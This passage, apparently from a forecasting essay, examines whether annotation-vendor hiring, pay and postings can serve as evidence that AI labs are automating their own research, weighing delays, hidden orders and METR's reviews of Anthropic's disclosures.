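| February–March 2026 | xAI advertises for finance experts | OpenAI's pretraining loss begins to fall faster |
| June–July 2026 | Mercor reaches an annual revenue pace of $2 billion, and xAI pauses specialist hiring | Anthropic's models may cross the company's early-warning threshold for automated research |
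| October 2026 | Recruiters offer attorneys $400 an hour | METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed; Google DeepMind reports no significant speed-up |
| November 2026 | Mercor raises $750 million | OpenAI publishes its loss record, and Google DeepMind's chief credits self-improvement |

The July entry comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold.

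An index of total annotation hours would have been misleading, because hours grew through the months when AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research the most. A forecaster who treated the lack of a fall as mild evidence against automation, with a likelihood ratio of 0.75, would have become less confident that research was being automated just as the direct evidence for it was getting stronger.

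The cuts to generalists in late 2025 came just as Anthropic's progress began to speed up, but this was probably a coincidence, and an analyst who took them as an early warning would have been right by luck. xAI and Meta's vendor made the cuts, not Anthropic, and METR thinks factors other than AI played a larger role in the acceleration at that point.

OpenAI's acceleration probably would not have appeared in annotation data. Labs use annotators' work mostly in the later stages of training, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's record that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from those later stages, and that pretraining then began to improve again. Pretraining research could therefore speed up first, without vendors noticing.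 If nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic, acceleration there would even raise demand for annotators, because large-scale reinforcement learning requires more rubrics and environments.

Google DeepMind's report is a problem for the inference itself. Writing code is much closer to research than grading chemistry answers is, so if AI can write most of a lab's code without a measurable speed-up, a lab could also automate most of its grading without a measurable speed-up.

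One year of data from a few labs can't establish a likelihood ratio, and nobody has published a history of AI-training jobs for programmers, the series most likely to have changed. But outsiders had better public evidence. In July 2026 METR argued that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, based on Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. METR's *Notes* lists both that argument and a later study of public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. A forecaster who already knows such figures should adjust their forecast even less in response to job postings, because only the new information in the postings counts.

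### Signals that come early or late

Annotation data can be useful even if they change after research does, as long as they change before a lab discloses better evidence. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February 2026, and the public learned of it nine months later. An annotation index that changed in August would have been six months late but still three months ahead of the announcement.

Some delays come from contracts. A lab that has paid for a year of legal rubrics may still receive them after its models can write their own, and an employer may keep dismissed annotators on its payroll, as xAI did. Most of these delays are probably short, because vendors' projects can stop within days. Caution causes a longer delay. A lab may run human and AI graders side by side for several training runs before it trusts the AI, or keep a vendor under contract in case the new method fails.

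Labs can also cut too early. Suppose a lab's managers expect models to write most of its rubrics by next spring, so they let a contract lapse in the fall. Postings fall before anything has been automated. The drop is still some evidence of what the managers expect, and they have seen internal results that outsiders haven't. But if the models can't do the work, the lab has to start buying again, and the drop in the index will have been a false alarm.

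Preparing for automation can even raise demand for human annotation. A lab that wants models to replace its graders first needs human grades to train the models and to test whether they agree with experts. It might double its orders for grades for six months and then stop. An analyst who saw only the rise would conclude that human work was becoming more important.

A forecast should include the expected delay from the start, because an analyst who tries several delays and keeps the one that fits best could find a match by luck. With five series and 13 possible delays, from six months early to six months late, the analyst has 65 chances to find one.

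### Hidden orders and inflated demand

Labs have good reasons to hide what they buy, and they can do so without deceiving anyone, by ordering through a vendor that outsiders don't track or hiring annotators themselves. In the example with a ratio of 2, suppose there is also a 20% chance that labs move the work out of sight, regardless of how much research AI does, and that this would look like a fall. The chance of an apparent fall then rises from 40% to 52% if AI does most of the research, and from 20% to 36% if it doesn't, so the ratio drops from 2 to about 1.4.

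Vendors have the opposite motive, because they profit from appearing indispensable. Mercor advertises a network of more than five million experts, according to TrustList, but only about 30,000 people, or 0.6% of the network, work for it in a given week. A vendor that loses orders can leave its advertisements up at almost no cost. If vendors hide half of all real falls, whether or not automation caused them, a visible fall is as informative as before, because the chance of seeing one is halved both with and without automation. But steady postings become weaker evidence against automation, because the ratio for seeing no fall rises from 0.75 to 80 ÷ 90 = 0.89.

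The more attention an index attracts, the more vendors gain by influencing it. Total contractor pay is harder to inflate than the number of job postings, because a vendor would have to spend the money or misstate its accounts to investors.

Direct evidence has similar weaknesses. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of Anthropic's report called it plausible that the company did exceed that factor, and METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Small differences around a factor of two matter because it is also part of the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the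 evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR recommended that the company report more leading indicators. Even if annotation data are weaker, they could be a useful check on such disclosures because they come from different people with different motives.

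### Which observations would count

An observation can be good evidence about the pipeline and nearly worthless about research, so the table separates the two.

| Observation | Automated pipeline | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers lose training work at vendors serving several labs, nobody else gains it, and training budgets rise | Strongly for, in coding | For; the best case for a ratio near 6 |
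| Experts' hours and pay fall in many fields while models keep improving in all of them | Strongly for | Weakly for |
| Generalists lose hours and experts gain them | For automated grading | Neither |
| A lab drops human graders, then hires them again because its models trained badly | Against | Weakly against |
| Human hours per coding task rise for a year, and vendors report that automatic checks keep failing | Against, in coding | Weakly against |
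| Total hours or vendors' revenue rise | Neither, without data on how much labs ordered | Neither |
| One vendor lays people off while its rivals grow | Neither | Neither |
| Recruiters advertise a record hourly rate | Neither | Neither |
| A vendor predicts that demand will keep growing | Neither | Neither |
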